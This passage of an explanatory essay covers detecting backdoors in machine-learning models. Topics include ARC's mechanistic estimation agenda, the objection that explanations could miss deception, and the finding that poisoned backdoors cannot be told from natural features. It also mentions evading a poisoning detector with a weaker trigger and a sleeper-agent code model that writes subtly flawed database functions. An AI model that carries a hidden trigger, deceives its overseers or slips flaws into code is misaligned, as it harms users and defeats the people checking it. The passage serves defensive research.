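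The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since adopted a goal that takes this into account. *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes methods that estimate a model's average output, such as its rate of catastrophic actions, at least as accurately as running it on random inputs for the same computing time. The methods must be *mechanistic*, which loosely means that they never assume unchecked inputs resemble checked ones. Suppose a model outputs 1 on all 100 inputs checked, out of $2^n$ possible inputs, and its structure suggests an average of zero. The estimate should then be $100/2^n$, not 1. This caution suits hidden behaviours because a tester who extrapolates from ordinary inputs will miss them.

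Such a method could estimate risks too rare for any test to reveal. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knew this structure could estimate the probability of catastrophe, $10^{-18}$, from about three million samples, whereas observing a catastrophe would take around $10^{18}$ samples.

In the variant called "train and explain", a second algorithm runs alongside training. It receives the same random numbers, takes about as long, and builds up an explanation as the weights change. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains that the algorithm watches training because, if somebody had obfuscated the finished weights, analysing them would be hopeless in the worst case.

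Checking a model is easier in one way when nobody has planted a backdoor. The company that backdoored random Fourier features could hand over all its random numbers without being caught, because it lied about how it had drawn them. In honest training nobody lies about this, so a full record leaves nothing out.

So far ARC has methods for networks with random weights, which have no learned structure to explain, and has reported partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example of structure turned into advice, and that continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign.

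In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a former ARC researcher is sceptical of the whole programme. An explanation of a language model has to take some facts as given, for example that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". It might also take as given that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, and could then miss deception. In a 2026 reply, ARC says it now plans to take only facts about the training data as given and to explain everything the model computes from them. A claim that the model always behaves well would be about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that favours simple facts should avoid it. Nobody has yet tested this on a model trained on real data.

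### Planted and natural features in the same data

A developer who has all the training data may still be unable to tell whether a behaviour was planted. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Alaa Khaddaj and colleagues showed that nobody can distinguish a backdoor planted through poisoned examples from a natural feature without making assumptions about the structure of the data.

Suppose the bank's past data contain 200 applications from one postcode, all approved. Someone may have inserted them so that the trained model would approve anyone who gives that postcode, or a local employer may have guaranteed the loans. The data are the same in both cases, and so is the distribution of models trained on them. The total variation distance between the two distributions is zero, so neither more computing time nor access to the weights would help tell the cases apart.

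Every defence against poisoned data must therefore rely on an assumption about how the poisoned examples differ from the rest. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. A feature is strong if training examples that contain it have a large effect on the model's answers to other inputs that contain it. Their detector has a provable guarantee under this assumption, and it also worked well in their experiments. Someone planting a backdoor could try to evade the detector by choosing a weaker trigger.

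For a model that nobody backdoored, this result matters less than it seems. It rules out learning where a behaviour came from, but the bank can still discover that the model approves everyone from one postcode and decide whether it wants that. The same applies to the developer of a possibly deceptive model, because a dangerous behaviour needs fixing whether or not anyone intended it.

### Models in service

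No widely known public report describes a cryptographic backdoor in a machine-learning model that people use. Most of the malicious models that security companies have found on public sharing sites contain ordinary harmful code that runs when someone opens the file, and a scanner can find that code without analysing the weights.

The absence of reported backdoors is weak evidence that none exist, because a well-made backdoor would produce no reports. Suppose ten backdoored models had been in service for four years, and each had a 1% chance per year of being exposed by a leaked key or an employee. The chance of hearing nothing would be 67%. Someone who initially thought this scenario and a world without backdoors equally likely would, after hearing nothing, lower the probability of the scenario only from 50% to 40%.

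The backdoor's effects might go unnoticed. The code-writing sleeper agent in Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* produces a database function that looks much like the safe version, and spotting the flaw takes specialist knowledge. A reviewer who did notice it would probably assume it was an ordinary mistake.

A company that offers its model only over the internet can put the signature check in the ordinary software that passes requests to the model, without hiding anything in the weights. Its customers can only send queries, so the black-box theorem applies to them in full.

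There are also reasons to expect few such backdoors. The white-box constructions that come with proofs either apply to kinds of network that companies rarely deploy or add noise to the weights, which customers may not expect. Someone who wants to corrupt a language model can instead poison its training data, which takes less expertise and, judging by the audits, often escapes detection.

Conventional software offers one precedent. In 2006 the US standards agency NIST approved a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. The following year, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen its constants could know a secret that let them predict its output. The researchers could not show that anyone knew such a secret, and companies kept using the generator. NIST advised against it only in 2013, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden pointed to the National Security Agency.
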